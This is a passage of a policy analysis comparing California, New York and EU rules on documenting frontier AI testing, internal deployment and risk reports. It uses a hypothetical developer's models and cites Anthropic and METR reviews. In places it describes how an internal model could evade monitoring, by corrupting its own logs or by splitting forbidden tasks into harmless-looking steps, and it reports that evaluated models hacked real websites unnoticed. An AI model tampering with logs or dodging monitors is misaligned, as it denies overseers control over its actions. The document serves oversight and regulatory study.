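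The evidence about industry's role is mixed. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, wanted Hochul to veto the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the New York industry group Tech:NYC wanted the act to resemble California's more closely. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC preferred some of the original wording and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. When Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards less "patchwork policy". Both opponents and supporters of the act had held fundraisers for Hochul, whose spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions.

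None of this shows that anyone objected to test records in particular. In the final talks, the sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and a new oversight office, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The article lists the test based on computing costs and the ban on releasing unsafe models as losses. It doesn't list test records as a win or a loss, and the San Francisco Public Press doesn't include them among the major losses either. The clause most likely disappeared as a side effect of adopting California's text, with few people noticing.

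#### Whether the old duty was ever in force

It probably was, from 19 to 26 March 2026. The argument depends on the dates and on the amendment's effective-date clause:

1. The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so that day was 19 March 2026. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a copy of the old section, carries the same date.
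2. Both houses had passed the amendment by 11 March, but it didn't reach Hochul until 20 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).
3. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's print, moved the original act's start to 1 January 2027. That change took effect immediately, which means on signing. The repeal of the old text and the arrival of the new one take effect when the original act does, so they moved to January as well.

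The amendment does not backdate the new start date, so on a plain reading the old text came into force on 19 March and stopped applying on 27 March, when its start date moved into the future. The new text replaces it on 1 January 2027, before it can apply again.

A developer could reply that an act whose start date is 1 January 2027 can't have been in force the previous March. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) slightly supports that reply, since it lists three laws for 19 March but not the RAISE Act. But whoever compiled the list may have expected Hochul to sign in time. Gounardes's spokesman had expected it, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if the legislature missed 19 March, "we are not doing our jobs correctly".

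The gap is unlikely to matter in practice. It would matter only if a developer started using or released a new model in those eight days and the Attorney General wanted to bring a case under a text that the legislature had already voted to replace.

DIGIT could still bring back something similar by regulation. Its power to add requirements mentions only reporting and publication, so a duty to report or publish detailed test results would seem to fit, but a duty merely to keep test records fits less well. DIGIT would have to justify a record-keeping duty under its general authority to write rules that implement the law.

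### A test record for R1 and H

The table shows what a good record of the hacking test might look like. The company runs the test in February 2027, before staff start using R1. The hash in the first row is a short code calculated from the weights file. It changes if even one weight changes, so it is a much better label than a name.

| Field | R1 | H |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | R1, final; hash 7f3a…; trained from P | H; hash c91e…; trained from R1 |
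| Date and testers | 10 February 2027; internal security team | 12 February 2027; same team |
| Tasks | 120 practice servers, task set version 3 | Same |
| Tools | Command line; no internet; no company code | Same |
| Safeguards | Trained to refuse; no output filter | None |
| Elicitation | Best of three prompts; one attempt per task; two-hour limit | Same |
| Scoring | Automatic: success means retrieving a hidden file | Same |
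| Result | 18 of 120 (15%); refused 71 | 66 of 120 (55%); refused none |
| Transcripts | All 120 saved | All 120 saved |
| Difference from real use | From 1 March, staff give R1 company code and internal tools | Only testers use H |

The team kept the tasks, tools and elicitation the same, so the refusal training probably explains most of the difference between the scores. Someone who saw only R1's result would underestimate by a factor of more than three what a thief could do with the weights. As the last row indicates, the test also provides little evidence of what R1 could do with access to the company's own systems, which is how staff will use it.

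The next table shows which of these fields each set of rules would require. The state column assumes that the company deploys the model, since otherwise no transparency report is required. The two EU columns assume that the model is on the market, or that the company relies on the test in its report on R2. The final column applies the repealed New York clause as if it were still law.

| Field | California and New York | Annex XI, Section 2 | The Code | Repealed New York clause |
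|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | No | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Date and testers | Only the extent of outside involvement | No | Partly: the testers' access and resources | Not expressly |
| Tasks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools | No | Not expressly | Yes, as part of how the test ran | Yes, if a repeat needs them |
| Safeguards | No | Not expressly | Yes | Yes, if a repeat needs them |
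| Elicitation | No | Not expressly | Yes | Yes, if a repeat needs it |
| Scoring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts | No | No | At least five random samples | No |
| Difference from real use | No | Partly, as a limitation | Partly | No |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The Code's last entry is "partly" because a signatory must show that its results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, but can choose how. The Code suggests describing how the test environment differs from real conditions as one way to do this.

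### A complete file that doesn't identify the checkpoint

Suppose instead that the security team ran the 120 tasks in January on a checkpoint from late in R1's training run, and recorded the model only as "R1". The model then trained for several more weeks before staff began to use it. In August the company prepares its Model Report for R2, judges that the R1 results are still appropriate, and reuses them.

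The report describes the tasks, tools, scoring and elicitation, and gives every result. It includes five random transcripts, all genuine, but a transcript doesn't normally show which weights produced it. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires a description of the versions on the market or in use, so the company describes R1 and R2 and leaves out the January checkpoint, which is neither on the market nor in use. Measure 7.3 requires a comparison of scores across versions, but the company has only one set of scores, under the name R1.

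The company has included every item on the list and has not lied. California and New York require even less. There, the company can probably comply with one sentence reporting that R2's hacking ability is below its danger threshold and a short account of the assessment.

The AI Office could object that results from January were not "still appropriate" in August. The Code's rule of interpretation, which favours the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, would support the objection. To object, the AI Office would first have to know about the January checkpoint. It could request the more detailed description under Measure 10.1, but that would help only if the testers had noted at the time which file they loaded.

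Recording a hash would take the testers very little effort and would show which file they had used. Repeating the test would also require the file itself. The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, but it doesn't require them to keep the weights for as long as they keep the test results.

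## Assessing risk from internal use and reporting it to California and New York

R1 needs no transparency report, but California and New York still require the example company to explain in its frontier AI framework how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must also send each state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks. It can do both without naming R1, and the first summary to cover the model may arrive weeks or months after staff start using it.

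### Internal use in the framework

California requires a large developer to cover ten topics in its framework. Two directly concern internal use. The developer must describe how it conducts the review before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Suppose the company logs every command R1 runs, and a second model checks the logs for signs of trouble. R1 writes much of the company's software, possibly including the logging software. It could circumvent the monitoring by introducing a bug that drops some of its own commands from the log, or by splitting a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. The hacking test in February gave R1 no access to company code, so the test provides almost no evidence about either possibility. The company would need another test, perhaps on a copy of its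 internal systems where R1 can access the logging code.

Neither state requires that test unless the developer promises it in its own framework. For example, a company might promise that before more than 100 staff use a new model, the security team will review the model's test results and the head of safety will approve the use in writing. That promise would define "extensively" for this company, and keeping it would produce a dated record. If several hundred engineers got R1 on 1 March without the written approval, the company would have broken the law. A company that promised only to "review risks as appropriate" would not have to produce a dated record like this to keep its promise.

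Developers can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. The company could apparently raise its limit from 100 staff to 1,000 on 27 February, give R1 to 400 engineers on 1 March without a review, and publish the change on 29 March. Having to justify the change publicly is some deterrent, but the company can do so after the engineers already have access.

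New York's wording is slightly stronger than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in New York, while in California it describes how it "approaches" them. A page of general principles is therefore harder to defend in New York.

### What the summary clause leaves open

Both states require a large developer to summarise "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. Taken alone, this wording covers assessments the developer has made but doesn't require it to make one.

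The legislatures also set no minimum length for the summary and didn't require it to include methods, test results or a description of safeguards. Since the clause refers to the developer's frontier models in general, the company could cover R1 and H together without naming either. It could leave out P, because P is not a frontier model under either state's law. The company doesn't have to file anything before staff start using a model.

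The company might therefore send two sentences: "This quarter we assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models under our framework. We judged the risk low and our safeguards adequate." The Attorney General could argue, with some justification, that this is a conclusion rather than a summary of an assessment, because it doesn't explain how the company reached its judgement. But there is no list of what the summary must contain.

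The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should also cover a confidential summary, because it isn't limited to published statements. If the company knew that R1 had tampered with its logs in a test and still wrote that its safeguards were adequate, it would have trouble claiming good faith.

The clause is broader than it may look in two respects. First, it appears to cover assessments that find no material risk. A developer could argue that these aren't assessments of catastrophic risk, because both laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk. But the provisions on how developers submit summaries refer to assessments of the "potential" for catastrophic risk, which undercuts that argument.

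The other concerns assessments by outsiders, since the legislatures didn't limit the clause to assessments that the developer makes itself. The evaluation organisation METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns the risk of "rogue deployment", roughly agents running inside a company without its permission or control. On a literal reading, each of the four companies would have owed California a summary of METR's findings about its own frontier models, where those findings concerned catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

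#### Whether the framework duty fills the gap

On a narrow reading, a developer owes a summary only if it has made an assessment, and the framework duty changes little because the approach the developer has to describe may be to assess internal use rarely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the committee's members had before them that September, supports this reading. It says the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If the example company promised one assessment of internal use each November, it could use R1 from March to November with nothing to summarise.

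On a broad reading, the two duties together mean that some assessment of R1 should exist by 1 March and that the company has to summarise it at the next filing date. A developer can't describe how it assesses a risk that it never assesses, and it must implement and comply with what it describes. The duty to explain how it reviews assessments before extensive internal use also makes little sense if there are no assessments to review. SB 53 requires that the act be construed liberally to effectuate its purposes, and its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

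The broad reading seems better on whether a developer must assess internal use at all. A framework that omitted internal use would lack a required topic, and one that addressed it only by promising never to assess it would be close to absurd. The broad reading helps much less with the other gaps, because the developer still decides how often to assess, whether to assess models individually or as a group, and how much to put in the summary. Even a diligent company could therefore comply without telling either state that R1 exists.

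### The first possible filing about R1

Suppose the company files on the last day of each calendar quarter. It assesses R1 in February 2027, and several hundred engineers start using the model on 1 March. The first scheduled filing that could cover R1 is due on 31 March, 30 days after wide use begins. The filing is due on the same date in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January.

That is close to the best case. If the company tests R1 with access to its own code only after the rollout and finishes in April, the results belong in the filing of 30 June, 121 days after 1 March. Even if the company assesses a model beforehand, staff who start using it early in a quarter could do so for nearly three months before a filing.

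Developers can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule". In California, the developer sets the schedule and tells OES in writing, while in New York the developer requests one and DIGIT has to agree to it. If the company filed once a year on 31 December, California would first receive a summary covering R1 on that date, 305 days after 1 March and four months after R2 went on the market. A yearly schedule is probably hard to call reasonable when the default is quarterly, but OES cannot reject it, so the Attorney General would have to argue in court that it is unreasonable.

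### Who receives the summaries and who may see them

OES receives the summaries through a secure online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the portal, repeats the statutory clause and adds no instructions about what the summaries should contain. Developers and members of the public use the same portal to report critical safety incidents. New York's law requires DIGIT to set up its own confidential channel.

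The table compares the rules for a summary in each state.

| | California (OES) | New York (DIGIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Default interval | Three months | Three months |
| Another reasonable schedule | Developer specifies it | Developer requests it and DIGIT must agree |
| Staff access | People with a specific need to know | People authorised to know |
| Passing it to other bodies | No express power | Any governmental entity, at DIGIT's discretion |
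| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, but the exemption cites the wrong section |
| Duty to review it | None | None |
| Office's annual report | Covers incidents only | Covers incidents and anything else DIGIT considers relevant to frontier model safety |

Both offices must review the incident reports that developers submit, but neither law requires them to review the internal-use summaries. An official could legally file the company's two sentences unread.

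California's rules on passing documents to other bodies are also tight. OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. The provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries, and a court would probably infer that legislators left them out on purpose because they named two other kinds of report. OES might still show a summary to a lawyer in the Attorney General's office who was investigating the company, since the access rule requires personnel to have a need to know but doesn't specify whose personnel they must be. OES would find it much harder to justify giving a copy to a federal agency.

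New York's law, by contrast, lets DIGIT send summaries to other governmental entities, taking into account factors such as ongoing risks and the need for coordination. DIGIT must also consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The text doesn't restrict "governmental entities" to those of New York, so DIGIT could apparently pass the company's summary to the federal government, even though OES has no clear power to share an identical document with it.

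New York's exemption from public-records requests seems to contain a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use assessments made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's law puts this duty in the same section as the framework and transparency-report duties, and New York's drafters probably moved the clause without correcting the reference. A requester's argument that the exemption doesn't cover the company's summary would likely fail, because section 1421 requires no report of this kind and the exemption, read literally, would protect nothing. Copies that DIGIT sends to other governmental entities have a separate exemption without the error.

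#### Whether anyone has filed

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, so a large developer on the default schedule would have reached three filing dates by early December. The public has no official way to find out who met them, though developers may announce their own filings. OES's page gives no names or numbers, the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual report that OES must produce from January 2027 covers only incidents. DIGIT could include information about the summaries in New York's first annual report, due in January 2028, if it left out trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

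### The draft that would have made assessments public

An earlier draft of SB 53 required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. The draft's section on developers' duties included "Internal use assessment publication", according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis*, which is unedited output from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. The committee's analysis confirms that lawmakers replaced public disclosure of these assessments with confidential summaries to OES.

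Lawmakers made this change late in the process. The committee considered the revised bill on 11 September 2025, six days after the latest amendments, and the governor signed it before the end of the month. The committee's analysis lists the change among several made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. It doesn't identify who objected to publishing internal-use assessments. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended.

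The Legislature gave its own reason for secrecy in the act, finding that publishing these assessments could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. This is plausible for some of what an assessment contains. A detailed account of how R1 could evade the company's monitoring would help a thief or a disgruntled employee, and perhaps a later model trained on the text.

Commercial secrecy is another reason. In 2026, METR had unusually wide access at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

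Part of the case for publishing the assessments is that nobody, including OES, has a duty to read the summaries, whereas outside researchers, journalists and rival companies would have read published assessments closely. The Legislature accepted that argument elsewhere in the act, finding that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do. It could have protected secrets by allowing redactions, as the act does for the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish. The earlier draft also had a redaction procedure.

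Redaction would address most of the objection about public safety. It would address the one about trade secrets less fully, because a published assessment might lose its most useful parts, as METR's did. It is also reasonable to worry that developers would write blander assessments if they knew everyone would read them. But a developer that is allowed to send two sentences in confidence has little incentive to be candid either. Giving OES a full assessment and the public a redacted version would have served both aims better than the compromise that passed.

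### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes far more about its internal models than either state requires. Under its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it issues a public report on catastrophic risk every three to six months. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including any it runs only internally. It concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, which the company used heavily for coding and generating data before and after its public release, in some settings with no human operating it.

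The report has a separate section on a variant of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests, roughly similar to H in the example. So a developer can discuss a particular version in a risk assessment, and publish that discussion, without much difficulty.

These reports are not the summaries that SB 53 requires. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and notes in a footnote that it handles the statutory requirements in separate compliance frameworks. The ordinary meaning overlaps only partly with the statutory definition. For example, one of the report's four categories is the risk that AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations. That could be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but it meets the statutory definition only if it leads to a single incident of one of the listed kinds.

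#### Models used only inside the company

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models, an account of how the company reviews a model before internal deployment, and a long appendix on monitoring internal use. Automated systems do some of the monitoring afterwards by going through the logs. Other safeguards can stop an action before it takes effect, such as sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a model can reach) and reviews of proposed code changes.

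The report discusses two unreleased models, called Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes it as reserved for internal use and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2 is a real counterpart to R1, and SB 53 alone would not have required Anthropic to tell the public that it existed.

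Anthropic's argument about misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer would reject) shows what a full assessment of internal use involves. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The expected harm from each kind is the probability that it occurs, times the harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic then gives evidence that the expected harm from each is small. For instance, it argues that its models are bad at reasoning covertly, so monitoring would probably catch a model that was planning something.

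Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it. He also objects that Anthropic relies on monitoring that has failed before. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites, which the company did not notice until a later review. Axios reported that Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

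#### METR's reviews

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section in October, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

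That last finding matters for the state summaries because even the long public version gave a rosier picture of the monitoring than the internal one did. A summary of a page or two could mislead a reader much more without saying anything false, and OES has no express power to demand the assessment behind it.

In November, METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on another section. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A summary reporting only "low risk" would have matched METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk but omitted the disagreement.

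The August report covers the company's position on 15 July. Neither state sets a cut-off date for a summary. If the example company also left about a month between its cut-off date and its filing, the summary filed on 31 March 2027 would cover its position at the end of February, the day before R1's wide rollout.

#### What Anthropic has bound itself to do

Most of this openness is voluntary. Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his complaint that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length, defending the framework as necessary for flexibility and writing that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

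If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic can probably still comply with SB 53, since the act requires a developer to *describe* its approach to internal use. But a developer's duty to comply with its own framework has little effect when the framework contains few commitments. Anthropic could stop discussing models like Model 2 in its public reports without obviously breaching either state's law.

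### The 14-day wait

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable. The company is treating the wait as an experiment.

Checking such a promise requires the date the wait began, the date researchers first used the model for that purpose, and a rule about which checkpoints count. Suppose the example company adopted the same policy and counted from 10 February, when it tested the final checkpoint of R1. The wait would end on 24 February, before the rollout on 1 March. But if a researcher had been running experiments with a late-January checkpoint of R1 since the start of February, the company might have broken the policy in substance even though its records for the final checkpoint showed compliance.

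Neither California nor New York requires a developer to record either date. A decision to start or delay internal use isn't itself an assessment of catastrophic risk, so it doesn't have to appear in the quarterly summary, though the developer could mention it there as a safeguard.

If the developer wrote the wait into its frontier AI framework, however, it would have to comply with the wait and would need dated records to prove that it had. Dropping the wait would probably count as a material modification, which the developer would have to publish and justify within 30 days. A promise made only in an essay has a weaker legal effect. The developer would break neither state law merely by changing its mind, but falsely claiming later that it had observed the wait could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

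The EU's Code comes closer to requiring a record. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and a decision to hold back a new model for safety reasons would plausibly be one of them. The measure doesn't require the entry to identify the checkpoint or give the date researchers first had access.

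## Writing the EU model documentation and Model Report

A signatory needs two main documents by the time it releases a model with systemic risk in the EU. The model documentation describes what the model is and how the company built it, and the AI Office sees it only on request. The Model Report describes the model's systemic risks and why the company considers them acceptable, and the company must send it to the AI Office without being asked. The documentation barely covers internal use. Several parts of the Model Report do cover it, but the example company doesn't have to send a report until R2 goes on the market on 1 September 2027, 184 days after staff start using R1.

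### The Model Documentation Form

Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* lists what a signatory must have recorded when it places a general-purpose model on the market. The chapter includes a form for this, but a signatory may record the same information in another format.

Boxes next to each field show whether the answer can go to the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers" (companies that build the model into their own AI systems). A signatory should give downstream providers the answers marked for them without waiting for a request. In practice they may still have to ask. OpenAI, for example, directs customers who want its AI Act documentation to an online form. The AI Office must always request the information, giving a legal basis and a purpose, and can request only the items it strictly needs at the time.

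The table shows roughly how the form divides the information.

| Subject | AI Office | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name, names of publicly available versions, evidence of authenticity | The same, without the evidence of authenticity |
| Dates | First release anywhere and first release in the EU | The same |
| Parent models | Any model already on the market that this one modifies | The same |
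| Architecture | Short description, main design choices, number of parameters | Short description and a range for the number of parameters |
| Training | Main stages and techniques, with the reasons for key choices | Nothing |
| Data | Types, sources, amounts, selection, curation, and checks for bias and unsuitable material | Types, sources and curation |
| Computing | Training time, total operations and how the company measured them | Nothing |
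| Energy | Energy used in training, and the computing needed for a sample task | Nothing |
| Use | Intended uses, acceptable-use policy, suitable kinds of AI system | The same, plus the hardware, software and other means needed to integrate the model |

National authorities get less precise figures than the AI Office. For R2, the AI Office could learn that training took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, while a national authority would get only the order of magnitude, 10^26.

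R1 and H barely appear in R2's documentation. The field for the model's name covers only publicly available versions. The field for parent models covers only those already on the market, so the company would enter "N/A" unless its internal use of R1 had legally counted as placing R1 on the market in March. As evidence of authenticity, the company can give a hash if it distributes the weights, or a web address if customers use the model as an online service. A web address doesn't identify a checkpoint, because the company can replace the weights without changing the address.

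R1 could still appear in the fields on training. If R1 generated synthetic training data for R2, the company must describe the models and methods it used to generate that data. But the AI Office could read that description without learning that several hundred engineers had been using R1 every day.

### Risk assessment before the report is due

The work behind a Model Report starts long before release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment before release, in addition to lighter evaluations during development. Signatories must describe and justify their "trigger points" for the lighter evaluations in their Safety and Security Framework. A trigger can be, for example, an amount of training, a date or a new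 tool.

Suppose the example company sets triggers to evaluate a model after every 10^25 operations of training beyond P, when more than 100 staff get access to it, and when it gets access to company code. R1's training added 3 × 10^25 operations to P's total, so the company evaluates it three times during training. The rollout on 1 March sets off the other two triggers, which one more evaluation could cover. By early March the company should have at least four sets of results on R1 or its earlier checkpoints, although each may come from a simple automated test.

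The company doesn't have to send these results to the AI Office when it gets them. If a result looks worrying, the company has to assess the model more thoroughly and may need to do a full assessment.

It is less clear how much evidence the company needs before staff start using R1. Measure 1.2 ties the full assessment to release and to later updates of the Model Report, not to internal use. But Measure 4.2 forbids a signatory to proceed with the *use* of a model unless it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. That determination must include a safety margin for problems such as later gains in ability, tests that did not bring out all of the model's abilities, and safeguards being bypassed.

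Together, these measures seem to require the company to make a reasoned decision about R1 by 1 March, but possibly on less evidence than it would need for a release. The AI Office would not receive an account of that decision for another six months unless it asked for one.

### What goes into the Model Report

The Code includes a form for the model documentation but no template for the Model Report. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list the report's contents, which include the evaluation results and samples under Measure 7.3.

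#### Past use and current versions

Under Measure 7.1, the company must describe the model's past and expected use. This expressly includes any work the model does in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. The Commission treats P, R1, H and R2 as one model, so R1's work inside the company should count as past use in R2's report.

This kind of use matters because a fault in one model can affect the next. If R1 graded answers during R2's training and tended to reward confident mistakes, R2 could learn to make them. If R1 also graded R2's safety tests, it might miss the same mistakes. An official who knew R1 had done both would have good reason to ask whether a person had checked its grading.

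The same measure requires a description of the versions that are, or soon will be, "made available on the market and/or used", including how their safeguards and risks differ. R1 belongs in this description because staff use it. H probably does too, because the Code's definition of "use" makes no exception for testing.

The better reading of "and/or" is that a company must describe any versions on the market and any versions in use. A company might argue that the phrase lets it describe only the released version, but this argument is weak because the same logic would let it describe only its internal versions and leave out the one it was selling.

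However, the description of versions covers only the present and near future. If the company moved all its staff from R1 to R2 in August, it could leave R1 out of that part of the report. It would still have to describe the work R1 had done, but it would not have to identify which version did it.

#### Intended behaviour

The company must also specify how it intends the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and principles, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user input).

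In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that this requirement exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards fit the risks. Chan concludes that the company must include every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk, such as limits on how far a model may act without a person's approval. Those limits matter at least as much for R1, which works on the company's own code, as for a public chatbot.

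The Code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, but one model often runs with several. Chan concludes that a signatory must provide the prompts for all of its own AI systems that use the model. Chan's examples are all public products, such as websites and mobile apps, but an internal coding tool is also one of the company's AI systems. If Chan is right, the company should submit R1's prompt along with those it uses for R2's customers. Chan adds that the AI Office could probably request the prompts anyway under Measure 10.1, as part of the description of how the company integrates the model into AI systems.

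Chan suggests that the AI Office look for omissions by comparing the specification with the company's advertisements, its Framework and its evaluations. This would work less well for R1, because the company doesn't advertise a model it never sells. The AI Office would have to compare documents that nobody outside the company had much chance to check.

#### Reasons for proceeding

Under Measure 7.2, the company must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to proceed with the model's "development, making available on the market, and/or use", including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. R2's report should therefore cover both the February decision to let staff use R1 and the decision to release R2.

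A useful account would name the people responsible. The Code requires each signatory to allocate four roles, which the European Commission's study of Commitment 8 lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. If the head of research owned the risk from R1 and wanted R1 in use quickly, the AI Office would want to know whether anyone independent had reviewed the decision. Measure 7.2 doesn't expressly require the names or the date.

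*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that nobody compels developers to disclose their safety choices *as decisions*. These choices include what a developer means by "safe", which evaluations it treats as conclusive, and when it stops testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that makes such choices visible without dictating them. The objection is somewhat too broad for signatories, who do have to explain the decision to proceed, but it fits smaller choices better. If the company planned eight weeks of tests on R1 and stopped after three, it could describe the tests it ran and the final approval without mentioning that it had planned more.

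A company may also want to justify a risk by pointing to its competitors. Some frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses for when a rival releases a potentially unsafe system and the company considers responding by advancing its own. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office emphasised that companies should rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

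#### Plans and wider changes in risk

Measure 7.3(4) requires the company to describe, at a high level, how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models. The company must also describe how future versions and "more advanced models" may differ in their abilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it plans. If R1 will help to build R2's successor, the company should say so here. The Code treats such plans as subject to change, so a company that later changed course in good faith would not have misled anyone.

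Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risks the AI Office has to consider. The Code's examples include a new way to improve models' abilities, a much more efficient architecture, a technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites, and reasoning that people find harder to read. Such changes can come from a model's development or use as well as its release. If R1 discovered a training method in May that halved the computing needed for a dangerous ability, the company should describe it in R2's report, though probably without enough detail for anyone to copy it.

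### What R2's report must include about R1 and H

The table applies these measures to the example, on the assumption that R1 and H are still in use on 1 September.

| Part of the report | R1 | H |
|---|---|---|
| Use (7.1) | Writing software and running experiments, and any part in building, overseeing or testing R2 | Testing for dangerous abilities |
| Versions (7.1) | A version in internal use, with its safeguards and how its risks differ from R2's | A version without refusals, with the added risk if someone steals or misuses it |
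| Intended behaviour (7.1) | Limits on acting without approval, and probably the internal tool's system prompt | That the company intends it not to refuse |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Why the risks of internal use are acceptable, and how the company decided to start | Why the risks of keeping and using it are acceptable |
| Plans (7.3(4)) | Any part in developing R2's successors up to the end of February 2028 | Probably nothing |
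| Changes in risk (7.5) | Any major discovery from its experiments | Probably nothing |

The company could still cover R1's past use in one sentence, such as "Staff have used earlier versions of the model for software development and research." That would be inadequate if R1 also graded R2's training data or safety tests, because the Code specifically calls for information on use in developing and evaluating models. Otherwise, to seek more detail, the AI Office would have to rely on the more general principle that the detail in a report should be proportionate to the risk.

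A more informative version might read: "From 1 March 2027, about 400 engineers used R1 to write software, including part of the system that monitors R1. R1 graded a third of R2's training data, and staff checked 2% of those grades." Measure 7.1 does not expressly require the start date, the number of users or the share that staff checked, but an official could use those details to ask much better questions.

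### When the company must send and update the report

The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. Unlike the public documents that the states require, this report can contain redactions only where national security law requires them.

Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory then has to send an interim report at once, containing only its reasons for proceeding and the wider changes in risk. For a release on 1 September 2027, the rest, including the description of past use and the comparison of R1, H and R2, could reach the AI Office as late as 22 September, 205 days after R1's rollout.

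#### Updates after release

Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, better testing methods, or a material change in the model's abilities, tools or use.

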